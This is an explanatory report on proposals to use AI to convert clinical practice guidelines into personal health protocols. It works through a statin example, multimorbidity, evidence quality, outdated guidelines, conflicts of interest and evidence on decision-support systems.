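# Using AI to turn clinical guidelines into personal health protocols: methods, evidence and barriers

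## Clinical guidelines and the proposal to personalise them with AI

In a clinical practice guideline, an expert panel that has reviewed the research recommends how to care for a particular group of patients, such as adults with high blood pressure or women with early breast cancer. The organisations that issue guidelines, called guideline bodies, include NICE in the UK, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) in the US and many specialist medical societies. Guidelines are written for groups of patients, so someone still has to work out what they imply for each individual. This is usually a clinician who has a short appointment and many other things to cover.

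Researchers, technology companies and at least two governments now propose using AI to do part of this work. Their systems would compare a person's records, test results and circumstances with the relevant guidelines, then produce a personal health protocol, which is a plan of tests, treatments, habits and follow-up for that person.

### How a panel reaches a recommendation

A guideline starts from a question narrow enough for research to answer. Panels usually frame it by patients, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). For example, a panel might ask whether a daily statin, compared with a placebo, prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths in adults without heart disease. Reviewers then fix a search plan, collect the studies that fit and extract the numbers. Parts of this process are routine enough for software to do. In *GUIDE* (2026), a system that helps panels write guidelines,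 two AI agents running on different models search the literature separately, and a reviewing component brings in the human experts if the results are very different. The experts still make the clinical judgements and the final decisions.

Many guideline bodies make those judgements using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that an international working group has developed since 2000. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty is how sure the panel is that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and it can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for bias, for results that disagree, for patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question, for wide margins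 of error, and for signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large.

The strength of a recommendation, either strong or conditional, expresses how firmly the panel advises the action. To set it, the panel also weighs benefit against harm and considers patients' values, cost and feasibility. A panel can therefore issue a conditional recommendation despite high-certainty evidence, when the benefit is small and sensible people would make different choices. A strong recommendation implies that nearly every informed patient would want the treatment, while a conditional one implies that the clinician and patient need to discuss it. Software that keeps the action but omits the strength presents a conditional recommendation as an instruction.

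The panel then debates the wording and votes. Producing a guideline can take many people. A group of 33 wrote the guideline on dyslipidemia, meaning unhealthy levels of cholesterol and other blood fats, for eleven organisations (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026). The two lead organisations, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA), each had their own committee review the text before publication.

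### One recommendation, taken apart

*Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) is a shorter example from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that advises American clinicians on screening and preventive medicine. Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. The recommendation can be divided into a population, a condition, an action and a strength.

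| Population | Condition | Action | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 40 to 75 with no cardiovascular disease and at least one risk factor (abnormal blood fats, diabetes, high blood pressure or smoking) | Ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event of 10% or more | Prescribe a statin | B |
| The same adults | Ten-year risk of 7.5% to less than 10% | Selectively offer a statin | C |
| Adults aged 76 or older with no cardiovascular disease | None | No recommendation for or against starting | I (insufficient evidence) |

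The Task Force uses its own letter grades, not GRADE's. It has "moderate" certainty in both recommendations, but the expected benefit is at least moderate for the B and at least small for the C. The advice also has exclusions that a system must take into account. It does not cover people with an LDL ("bad") cholesterol above 190 mg/dL or an inherited form of very high cholesterol, whose risk is high enough to need other guidelines.

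Paul, an invented patient, is a white man of 55 who smokes. He has no heart disease or diabetes and takes no medicines. His systolic blood pressure is 128, his total cholesterol 200 mg/dL, his HDL ("good") cholesterol 50 and his LDL 125. The Task Force suggests estimating risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, a calculator that uses these values together with age, sex and race. For Paul, the equations give a ten-year risk of 10.4%. The B recommendation applies because he is in the age range, smoking counts as a risk factor, and his risk is above the 10% threshold. His doctor should therefore explain the reasons and, if he agrees, prescribe a moderate-intensity statin.

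Across 15 trials that the Task Force pooled, people on statins had 0.72 times the comparison groups' risk of a cardiovascular event. The same effect would lower Paul's ten-year risk from 10.4% to 7.5%, a reduction of 2.9 percentage points, so about 34 men like him would have to take the drug for ten years for one of them to avoid an event. Given the margin of error on the 0.72, the reduction could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.7 points. The trials that the Task Force reviewed followed people for 3.3 years on average, so the ten-year figure assumes that the effect lasts.

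Small changes in Paul's data can change the recommendation. If the nurse had read his blood pressure as 120, an ordinary variation within one day, the equations would put his risk at 9.3%, and the recommendation would change from "prescribe" to "selectively offer". If he did not smoke, his risk would be 5.6% and he would have no listed risk factor, so neither recommendation would apply. The Task Force cautions that the equations overpredict risk in broad populations.

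Recommendations also depend on which body issues the guideline. The 2026 ACC/AHA guideline replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT, a newer calculator that generally gives lower risk estimates. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied both to national survey data from 24,199 adults and found a median ten-year risk of 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% with PREVENT. The guideline lowered its thresholds to match. Its strongest recommendation, class 1, starts at a ten-year risk of 5%, while the weaker class 2 starts at 3% and also includes adults under 60 whose thirty-year risk is 10% or more. *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis for clinicians, treats 3% on PREVENT as roughly equivalent to the old 7.5%. If PREVENT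 gives Paul a risk of 4.4%, the ACC/AHA guideline would make a statin a weaker, more negotiable suggestion, while another respected body would have his doctor prescribe one based on the same blood test.

Diao and colleagues estimate that the new guideline reduces the number of US adults taking or recommended a statin by 3.0 million if doctors apply class 1, but increases it by 20.8 million if they apply class 2.

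The membership of guideline panels also changes. In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) described new Task Force appointees as a significant departure from the Task Force's traditional membership, and urged that primary care keep a strong voice in the work. Software built on a panel's recommendations is subject to changes in who sits on the panel.

### From a recommendation to a personal protocol

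A personal health protocol needs more detail than "take a statin". It needs the person's current data, as the blood pressure example shows, and a schedule. Paul's schedule would include a start date for the tablets, a repeat cholesterol test some weeks later, and an appointment for help with stopping smoking, which the Task Force covers in a separate recommendation that the statin text only mentions. The protocol also needs follow-up, so that someone or something notices if the test isn't done and recalculates his risk if he quits smoking. Finally, it needs rules for seeking help, such as calling the clinic the same day about muscle pain with dark urine, or calling an ambulance for chest pain.

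Guidelines provide some of these parts better than others. *Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI uses its sources, says that guidelines are meant to set generic professional standards, and points out that they rarely offer an alternative for patients who do not keep to the treatment. If Paul stops his tablets after a month, his protocol has to specify the next step, and the recommendation will not help much.

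Current AI systems have the same weakness. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes most health agents as treating each conversation as an isolated query. Drawing on about 40 earlier studies, it argues that an agent providing continuing care would need to return to unresolved concerns without waiting for the patient to raise them, count partial progress, and revise earlier assumptions when the person's circumstances or the guidelines change. The paper proposes a design and illustrates it with use cases, but does not yet test a working system.

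### Tools for clinicians and tools for patients

Most of these systems are built on a large language model (LLM, or "model"), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to read and write language. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may include a superseded guideline. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An agent is a system built on an LLM that takes several steps, keeps a record of the case and uses tools such as document search or a risk calculator.

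*FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) presents a retrieval system of this kind, built for doctors. It cuts guideline texts into short overlapping passages and stores each as a list of numbers that captures its meaning. When a doctor asks how to treat, for example, an 85-year-old woman with high blood pressure, cognitive impairment and a history of falls, the software pulls a summary from her electronic record, finds the passages closest in meaning to the summary and question combined, and gives the summary, question and passages to the model. The answer goes to the doctor, who can reject it. Software that gives health professionals case-specific advice is called clinical decision support.

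A patient-facing tool gives advice to the patient without a clinician in between. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes these tools from health-system AI partly by who controls them. Health systems govern the AI built into their records, whereas patients choose consumer tools themselves and often use them before any professional is involved. The paper also ranks the tools' functions by risk. Health education, sleep coaching and preparing questions for a visit are low risk, while managing a chronic disease, advising on medicines and interpreting symptoms are higher risk. A single conversation can include both.

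The wording of a single sentence can determine whether an agent is informing a patient or prescribing. The scoring rules in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for patient-facing agents, allow an agent to tell someone on the blood thinner warfarin that anti-inflammatory painkillers raise the risk of bleeding and that their doctor may suggest acetaminophen (paracetamol). They do not count a plain instruction to take acetaminophen instead of ibuprofen as good guidance, though a worried patient may well do the same thing after either statement. In US law, who receives the advice also affects whether a tool counts as a medical device.

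### Who proposes it

The most ambitious proposal comes from the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). In January 2026, its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invited bids for a patient-facing agent to manage heart failure and care after heart attacks. Developers are to train the agent on clinical guidelines, conversations between patients and doctors, electronic records and data from wearable devices. A clinician would prescribe the agent, which could then start and change prescriptions by itself for conditions such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol. A second AI system would supervise it and send doubtful cases to a human.

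In September 2026 ARPA-H named the winning teams and put the programme's cost at $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will build patient-facing agents, Stanford University will build the supervisor, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will try them in their health systems. In Updoc's design, a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the conversational model proposes against approved protocols before it is carried out. The long-term aim, according to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* overview, is to extend such agents to all chronic conditions.

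The UK government has promised that the NHS App will become a "doctor in your pocket", arguing that people who can pay for private care already get instant advice. Digital Health's *What does the 10 year health plan mean for digital?* describes two of the planned tools: "My NHS GP", which would ask about symptoms and give guidance for non-urgent problems, and "My Health", which would draw on test results and wearables. The target for the full app is 2028.

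Consumer companies start from the person's data more than from any guideline. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a service that connects to a user's health data and apps, and the company began releasing it to US adults in July 2026. In November Apple released a study app. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reports that the app answers personal health questions using only trusted medical research. Google's research prototypes include the coaching system in Xu and Heydari's *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (2025) and AMIE, whose treatment-planning agent searches only clinical guidelines.

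### The four premises

These projects differ in ambition, and their backers seldom set the argument out in full. Applied to guidelines, it has four premises:

1. Guideline bodies have already distilled expert knowledge into recommendations.
2. Many patients do not get the care that those recommendations describe.
3. AI can match the recommendations to one person's data.
4. People who receive the result will be better off.

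The statin example shows why it is useful to distil trials into guidelines. The Task Force reviewed 22 trials of the benefits of statins and reduced them to a few lines that a doctor can apply in minutes. A developer who starts from those lines does not have to teach a model to weigh the trials again.

The gap between recommended and delivered care is well measured, at least for cholesterol. In a study summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026), Abohashem and colleagues used US survey data from 2021 to 2023. Among adults who already had cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries, 38% were taking no cholesterol-lowering drug, and 80% had LDL cholesterol above the goal in the 2026 guideline. The 38% is better evidence of a failure in care, because guidelines had long recommended drug treatment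 for these patients, whereas the 2026 goals were set after the survey. The gap also differed by ethnicity in 2013–2014 figures cited by the USPSTF, with 58% of eligible white adults taking a statin, compared with 34% of eligible Hispanic adults.

Wider eligibility means such a gap can affect more people. *Anderson's statin study makes national headlines*, from CP3, a research centre at the University of Pittsburgh, reports that 87.5 million Americans without cardiovascular disease qualify for a statin under the 2026 guideline, or 56.6% of the group it covers. No health service can easily give that many people an unhurried conversation about a decision as finely balanced as Paul's.

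Matching recommendations to a person's data was possible before language models, but slow. Kabak and colleagues report that earlier European projects often needed three to six months to analyse the guidelines with clinicians, then another three to six months to build and test the software. A model that reads the guideline text directly could avoid most of this work. Ensuring that the resulting plan suits the patient is harder. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, warns that treatment advice can do more harm than looking up information, and asks evaluators to check whether a plan suits the individual patient as well as whether it agrees with the guideline.

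The fourth premise, that patients will benefit, does not follow from the other three. Abohashem and colleagues attribute the treatment gap to limited awareness among patients, inertia among clinicians, and barriers to getting or keeping up treatment. A tool that tells Paul he qualifies for a statin addresses his lack of awareness and may prompt his doctor to act, but it does not lower the drug's price or make him remember a daily tablet. ARPA-H intends to measure the effect directly. Health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care, then count hospital stays, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. Under the timetable in ARPA-H's call for bids, those trials begin two years after the awards, in autumn 2028.

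## How far a guideline can decide for one patient

Paul has one decision to make and no other illness, so a single recommendation covers most of what his doctor needs. Many patients are harder to match to a guideline. In 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or older on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had at least three long-term conditions, and 21% had five or more. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) cite these figures in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* and work out what happens when a doctor follows every guideline that applies to such a patient.

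### Five guidelines for one woman

Boyd and colleagues combined the leading guidelines for five diseases into one plan for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She had high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis (fragile bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), all of moderate severity. To keep the plan simple and cheap, they chose generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and, where possible, one drug for two conditions. The plan still required 12 drugs, taken in 19 doses at five times of day plus a weekly tablet, and cost $406 a month.

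| Disease | Drugs | Doses a day | Cost a month | Possible conflict with the rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | 2 | $39 | Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar and weaken glyburide |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | 5 | $140 | Aspirin can weaken lisinopril and, with glyburide, push blood sugar too low |
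| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen, omeprazole | 3 | $105 | Naproxen raises blood pressure, weakens hydrochlorothiazide and, with aspirin, makes bleeding more likely |
| Osteoporosis | Alendronate (weekly), calcium with vitamin D | 3 | $70 | Calcium can lower the level of alendronate in the blood |
| COPD | Ipratropium and albuterol inhalers | 6 | $52 | None known |

Besides taking her drugs, she has to check her feet and blood sugar, eat a diet low in salt and saturated fat, protect her joints, wear the right shoes and avoid anything in the air that irritates her lungs. She also has to do half an hour of aerobic exercise on most days, along with strength and flexibility exercises. Her clinicians have to give vaccines, run regular blood and urine tests, order a bone scan every other year and refer her for physiotherapy, an eye examination and lung rehabilitation. If diabetes has damaged the nerves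 in her feet, two guidelines may contradict each other, because the osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise and the diabetes guideline cautions that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

Boyd and colleagues constructed this case and followed no real patients, so the case can't show how often doctors prescribe such a plan or how many people it harms. They used their own judgement where the guidelines were vague, and they note that the effect of hydrochlorothiazide on blood sugar is probably small. Their review of nine guidelines for common diseases is firmer evidence. Only four addressed older people with several diseases. Only the diabetes guideline compared the time a treatment takes to work with the patient's life expectancy, and none discussed the burden of the whole treatment on patients or their carers.

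### Guidelines for multimorbidity

Multimorbidity means having two or more long-term conditions at once. Guidelines could be written for combinations of diseases, but Boyd and colleagues expected these to be unwieldy and to have little evidence behind them. The number of combinations supports their view, since fifteen common diseases can form 3,003 different sets of five and no one will run trials for each.

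Instead, guideline bodies have mostly added advice about common pairs of diseases or offered general principles. The *Guideline for the Management of Diabetes Mellitus in the Elderly in China* (2024), for example, tells doctors to be cautious with drugs that may weaken bones when an older patient with diabetes also has osteoporosis. That would help with two of the 79-year-old's five diseases. Among the bodies offering general principles, the American Geriatrics Society took up Boyd's case in *Advancing Evidence-Based Clinical Care for Older Adults With Multimorbidity* (2012), warning that single-disease guidelines can do complex older patients more harm than good. NICE's 2016 guideline on multimorbidity asks clinicians to consider the burden of treatment and the person's priorities.

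A clinician who follows principles like these still has to work out much of the answer for each patient. *Coping with complexity* (2015) shows this with a patient called Mary, who has high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and COPD. Treating blood pressure as high as hers cuts the risk of a stroke from 5.2% to 3.3% over about four years, and she would probably want that. NICE guidance also recommended an ACE inhibitor (the same type of drug as lisinopril) for her kidneys. But the trials behind that advice enrolled people with diabetes or with severe, worsening kidney disease, and aimed to prevent kidney failure, which is unlikely to be Mary's main concern. The drug would also put her at risk of falls and sudden kidney injury.

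To reach that judgement, someone had to go back to the trials and check whether Mary resembled the people in them. Guidelines were supposed to appeal to developers because they made this step unnecessary. Developers still have to do it for Mary, though perhaps not for Paul.

### The evidence behind recommendations

Even for patients with one disease, many recommendations have weaker support than their wording suggests. Cardiology guidelines label every recommendation with a level of evidence, so readers can check this. Level A means several randomised trials or one large one, level B means a single trial or observational studies, and level C means expert opinion.

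Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) examined the evidence levels assigned to recommendations in American and European cardiology guidelines, from A (the strongest) to C (the weakest). Of 2,930 recommendations from the American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association (ACC/AHA), 8.5% were level A and 41.5% were level C. Of 3,399 from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), 14.2% were level A and 54.8% were level C. Even among the ACC/AHA's strongest recommendations (class 1), only 14.2% were level A. The proportion of level A recommendations had not increased since earlier editions of the same guidelines.

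A newer count had similar results. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology, and AHA guidelines* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) covered 76 documents published from 2013 to 2024 and found that 14.1% of recommendations were level A and 46.0% were level C. The share at level A is far lower for some topics. In the ESC's 2025 guideline on heart disease in pregnancy, 1 of 208 recommendations is level A, according to *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines*.

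Level C advice can still be right. Some of it covers things nobody would test in a trial, and expert opinion is useful when there is no better evidence. But a protocol that lists a level A drug and a level C test in the same format misleads a person who has to decide which to give up. Guidelines print the levels, so a developer can easily include them in the plan.

### One relative benefit, several absolute ones

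Trials usually report a relative effect, such as the relative risk of 0.72 for statins, but patients experience an absolute one. The absolute benefit is the person's risk without treatment multiplied by one minus the relative risk, or by 0.28 for statins. Here are the results for Paul and two other people, one at about half his risk and one at about twice his risk.

| Ten-year risk without a statin | Risk with a statin | Absolute reduction | People treated for one to avoid an event |
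|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.4 points | 71 |
| 10.4% (Paul) | 7.5% | 2.9 points | 34 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 5.6 points | 18 |

A drug's harms often don't shrink along with its benefit. Suppose a drug that reduces heart disease events by 28% also gives 2 people in 100 a troublesome side effect, whatever their risk of heart disease. Among 100 people at 5% risk, it would prevent 1.4 events and cause 2 side effects. Among 100 people at 20% risk, it would prevent 5.6 events and still cause 2 side effects. The second group has a much easier choice, although the relative reduction is the same for both.

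Good guidelines report both the relative and the absolute effect of a treatment. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) gives the example of baricitinib, a drug for severe COVID-19. The World Health Organization's guideline reports that it lowers the odds of death by 17%, and that deaths fall from 130 to 110 per 1,000 patients. A personal protocol can improve on this by replacing the average patient's risk with the user's own, which is probably the clearest advantage software has over a printed page.

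The calculation assumes that the relative effect is the same for everyone. Boyd and colleagues point out that another disease can raise or lower the benefit of a treatment. A woman of 79 with lung disease may also die of something else before she gets a benefit that takes ten years to appear.

### How quickly recommendations go out of date

A guideline can be wrong simply because it is old. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) describes a check of 17 guidelines from a US government agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the reviewers could not decide about the last. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* reports that, in the same check, 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but half were out of date after 5.8. Shekelle and colleagues advise reviewing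 guidelines at least every three years.

Guidelines in fast-moving fields need more frequent updates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some panels kept "living" guidelines, which they revised as evidence came in. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from such guidelines and found a median life of 739 days overall and 354 days for recommendations about treatments.

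Retrieval doesn't help when the current edition of a guideline is out of date. In an example from Lima and colleagues, the ESC's 2021 heart failure guideline did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drug first used for diabetes, for patients whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood. Trials published just after the panel's deadline showed that the drugs reduce hospital admissions among these patients. The 2021 text was still the ESC's official advice in February 2023, so a system that followed it would have left out a useful treatment.

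Recommendations in the same guideline can also become outdated at different times. Shekelle and colleagues mention a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations, some of which could expire while others stayed sound. Software would therefore do better to store a date and review status for each recommendation than for each guideline.

### Who sits on the panel

Many experts who write guidelines take money from companies whose products they judge. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) reports that 45% of 14,764 guideline authors across 37 studies had at least one conflict of interest. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a systematic review, reports that 32% of authors had undisclosed payments in the ten studies that looked for them.

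Guideline bodies have rules on financial conflicts of interest. The ACC and AHA allow no more than half of a guideline's authors to have such conflicts, and bar those authors from voting on the products concerned. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* found that guidelines from 2014 to 2020 appeared to meet these limits, with about 40% of authors per guideline receiving payments. Less than 10% of the authors received over 80% of the money. The NCCN caps its panellists at $20,000 a year from one company and $50,000 in all, but *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest policy* reports that these totals leave out research funding and free meals. Khabsa, Itani and colleagues (2026) compared the policies of guideline organisations and found that only 25% described how the organisation evaluates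 and manages conflicts.

Nobody has shown clearly how much authors' conflicts of interest change the advice in guidelines. Lima and colleagues cite a review in which guidelines by conflicted authors were 1.26 times as likely to favour the product, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.69. That range is consistent with a sizeable bias or none. A doctor can ignore a recommendation they distrust, but AI software built on it repeats it to every user.

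### Which body to follow

The USPSTF and the ACC/AHA disagree about how firmly to recommend Paul's statin. Sometimes one body specifies a choice that another leaves open. Lima and colleagues compare the advice on children with septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. NICE recommended drugs to raise blood pressure but did not rank them, while the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group, prefers adrenaline and noradrenaline to dopamine. A system that used only the NICE guideline would have no basis for choosing among these drugs.

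A developer can't determine which cardiology guideline is right for a particular patient by choosing the body with the better overall methods. Gomes and colleagues scored guidelines on how rigorously the panels developed them, and the ACC/AHA averaged 36 points out of 56 against the ESC's 24. Nearly all the ACC/AHA documents described a systematic search for evidence, while 45 of the 47 ESC documents did not mention one. Yet on the 17 topics that both bodies covered in Fanaroff's review, the ESC rated a larger share of its recommendations as level A (13.3% against 7.5%), although the two work from similar evidence.

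With vaccines, this technical problem has become political. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and left the decision to parents and clinicians when the mother tests negative for the virus. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the dose for all newborns. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that by the following summer many paediatricians felt they could no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some were writing their own guidance.

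Two AI systems could now give the parents of the same newborn different advice, and each could show that it had followed an official guideline exactly. At least one government has chosen which sources its AI system should use. In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving answers "only from official government sources". Gounder put 37 questions to it in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and found both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, so they can be expected to change when those agencies change their advice.

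A system could instead present both positions with the evidence for each. That is more honest, but someone still has to choose which organisations to include, and parents who wanted a plan would have to settle a dispute between experts. At a minimum, a protocol should identify the organisation it follows and any other major organisation that disagrees.

### Three replies

Boyd and colleagues describe guidelines as recommendations that assume clinical judgement and attention to what the patient wants. Panels issue conditional recommendations knowing that some informed patients will refuse, so refusing one can be consistent with the guideline. This is a fair defence of guidelines but a weaker argument for automating them, because a system that replaces the clinician has to get that judgement from somewhere else. Boyd and colleagues add that doctors routinely adjust recommendations for individual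 patients, and that nobody has defined the best way to do it.

Another reply is that a personal system could handle the conflicts better than a hurried doctor, and do it openly. Google's AMIE already reads several guidelines at once, and *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) says that a patient with several conditions may need at least one guideline for each. Software can also easily check 12 drugs against one another, which is tedious for people. It could show the 79-year-old that her naproxen raises her blood pressure, works against one of her other drugs and adds to the risk of bleeding from her aspirin. Stopping it might also let her stop the omeprazole that protects her stomach, which would save three doses a day and $105 of the $406 a month, but her joints may hurt more. No guideline can settle how much pain is worth accepting to avoid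 those risks, but a system could explain the trade-off and ask her. Its estimates would be weak, because few trials have measured what naproxen or any other treatment does to people with her five diseases.

The last reply is that many people would otherwise get no expert advice, so a guideline-based plan should be compared with what they would have done without it, which may be nothing. This argument works best for people like Paul, who have one common risk, a well-tested treatment and perhaps no regular doctor. It is weaker for the 79-year-old. She probably sees several clinicians already, and a plan that added every missing recommendation could leave her worse off than the incomplete care she has. But her doctors can't easily cover everything on her list in a 15-minute visit, so she too could use help, mostly with deciding what to leave out.

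### Adherence as a measure of good care

Guideline adherence means that the advice given agrees with the recommendation that applies. It is easy to measure, and Fanaroff and colleagues note that in several areas of cardiology, patients do better when their care follows the guidelines. An adherence score would also reveal a serious fault, such as a system never suggesting a statin to people at high risk.

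Boyd and colleagues wrote when US insurers had begun to base part of doctors' pay on how closely they followed standards derived from guidelines, and they warned that this could reward the wrong care. Such schemes tend to count what is easy to count, such as yearly eye checks for people with diabetes, ahead of harder and more important work such as controlling their blood pressure. Doctors might also avoid patients whose illnesses would lower their scores.

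Training or grading an AI system on guideline adherence carries a similar risk. The 12-drug plan would get full marks, while a plan that dropped naproxen after a conversation about pain and bleeding would lose some, even if it suited the woman better.

Experienced clinicians also deviate from guidelines more often than novices do. Some of those deviations reflect good judgement about a particular patient, and others are habits from outdated training. An adherence score treats both alike, and it works poorly when there is no single right answer. Palepu and colleagues observe that two physicians given the same patient and information may choose different treatments because their circumstances differ. To tell a sensible deviation from a careless one, a grader has to read the reason given and check it against the patient's record, which takes far longer than matching a plan to a list.

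## Turning guideline text into rules and decision trees

To follow a guideline, or depart from it for a stated reason, software needs the guideline in a form it can apply to a patient's record. For decades this meant a computer-interpretable guideline, which experts produce by rewriting the text as formal rules. Language models can now do much of the rewriting, and some systems also use them to apply the rewritten guideline.

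### Rules written by hand

Paul's statin recommendation consists of a few conditions and an action, but turning it into a program requires decisions that a doctor makes almost without noticing. One condition is having no cardiovascular disease, and a medical record has no field for that. Before the program can run, someone has to list every diagnosis code that counts as cardiovascular disease, decide how recent the entry on Paul's smoking must be, and specify what the software does if his last cholesterol test was five years ago.

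Researchers have designed languages for these rules since at least the 1990s. Arden Syntax, one of the earliest, had no shared format for patient data, so a hospital that borrowed a rule had to rewrite the parts that fetched data from its own records. The current standard is Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which has one version for people to read and another for machines to run. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports that US programmes for measuring the quality of care use CQL widely, but translating a guideline into it is still slow. Experts from several fields have to turn ambiguous text, especially the exclusions, into strict logic and standard codes.

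Guideline bodies can do some of this conversion themselves. *Development of computable guidelines* describes three levels beyond ordinary text: semi-structured, structured and executable. The World Health Organization's SMART Guidelines follow a similar sequence, so that countries can adapt the rules without starting again from the text.

### Care plans for several conditions

C3-Cloud, a European project that ran from 2016 to 2020, tried to build care plans for patients like the 79-year-old woman with five diseases. It covered people with at least two of type 2 diabetes, heart failure, kidney failure and depression. The software was meant to reconcile conflicting recommendations from separate guidelines and suggest a plan that the patient and clinicians could view and update.

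The project tested its system in Spain, Sweden and the UK, in a trial described by von Tottleben, Grinyer and colleagues (2022) in *An Integrated Care Platform System (C3-Cloud) for Care Planning, Decision Support*. The trial was designed to follow 420 patients, mainly to find out whether they and their clinicians accepted the technology. The team also planned to compare the patients' use of health services with that of similar people who didn't have the system. The trial ran from November 2019 to April 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic limited its results. There were promising signs of acceptance, but the trial could not show whether the plans improved anyone's health.

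CAREPATH, a later project involving some of the same developers, produced rules for older people with several conditions as well as mild dementia or milder cognitive problems. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* (Gencturk, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote them. Clinicians assessed 52 guidelines, selected 25 and merged these into a single consensus guideline. Clinicians and engineers then drew flowcharts of the parts worth automating, turned the flowcharts into 296 rules, and gave each medical term a code. A blood creatinine test, for example, was coded as 2160-0, its number in an international list of laboratory tests.

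Rules are good at the scheduling that a personal protocol needs. One set of rules deals with diagnosing high blood pressure. If an undiagnosed patient has a reading of 150/95 in the clinic, the software suggests a period of home measurement and an appointment two to four weeks later. If the readings are still high, it suggests a diagnosis and a grade of severity. For a patient who has just started a blood pressure drug, it offers an appointment in a month and a blood test to check the kidneys, which the clinician can add to the plan by ticking a box.

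The CAREPATH team was more cautious about drugs and displayed advice on medicines as text for the clinician to read, rather than coding each prescription as a suggestion to accept with a click. This kept the specifications shorter and spared the clinician a long list of options whose side effects they would have to weigh. The clinician therefore still has to choose among the drugs, which was the hardest part of the 79-year-old's plan.

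Analysing the guidelines and building the software took months in these projects, and Kabak and colleagues, whose team helped build CAREPATH, have since turned to retrieval. Other developers use agents that read whole guidelines, without building a tree. There is also little evidence that multimorbidity guidelines help patients in practice, whatever technology is used. Nothacker, Paucke and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the German Clinical Practice Guideline for Multimorbidity*, ran a pilot trial of a digital tool because few studies had looked at how to put these guidelines into practice.

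### What decision support has done for care

There is much more evidence on decision support in general. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials, covering 1.2 million patients, of on-screen tools that prompt doctors to give recommended care. In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care. The tools raised this share by an average of 5.8 percentage points (margin of error 4.0 to 7.6), so more than half of patients still went without it.

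Patients' health changed much less. Thirty of the trials counted how many patients reached a goal, such as a blood pressure target, or avoided an event, such as a hospital readmission. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, an earlier review of 55 trials, found a similar pattern. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, while patients' outcomes improved in 11 of the 36 that measured them.

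The small size of the expected benefit explains part of the difference. If a prompt raised statin use by 5.8 percentage points among 1,000 men like Paul, another 58 would take the drug, and one or two fewer would have a cardiovascular event over the next ten years. That may be worthwhile if the prompt costs little, but a one-year trial would be unlikely to detect it.

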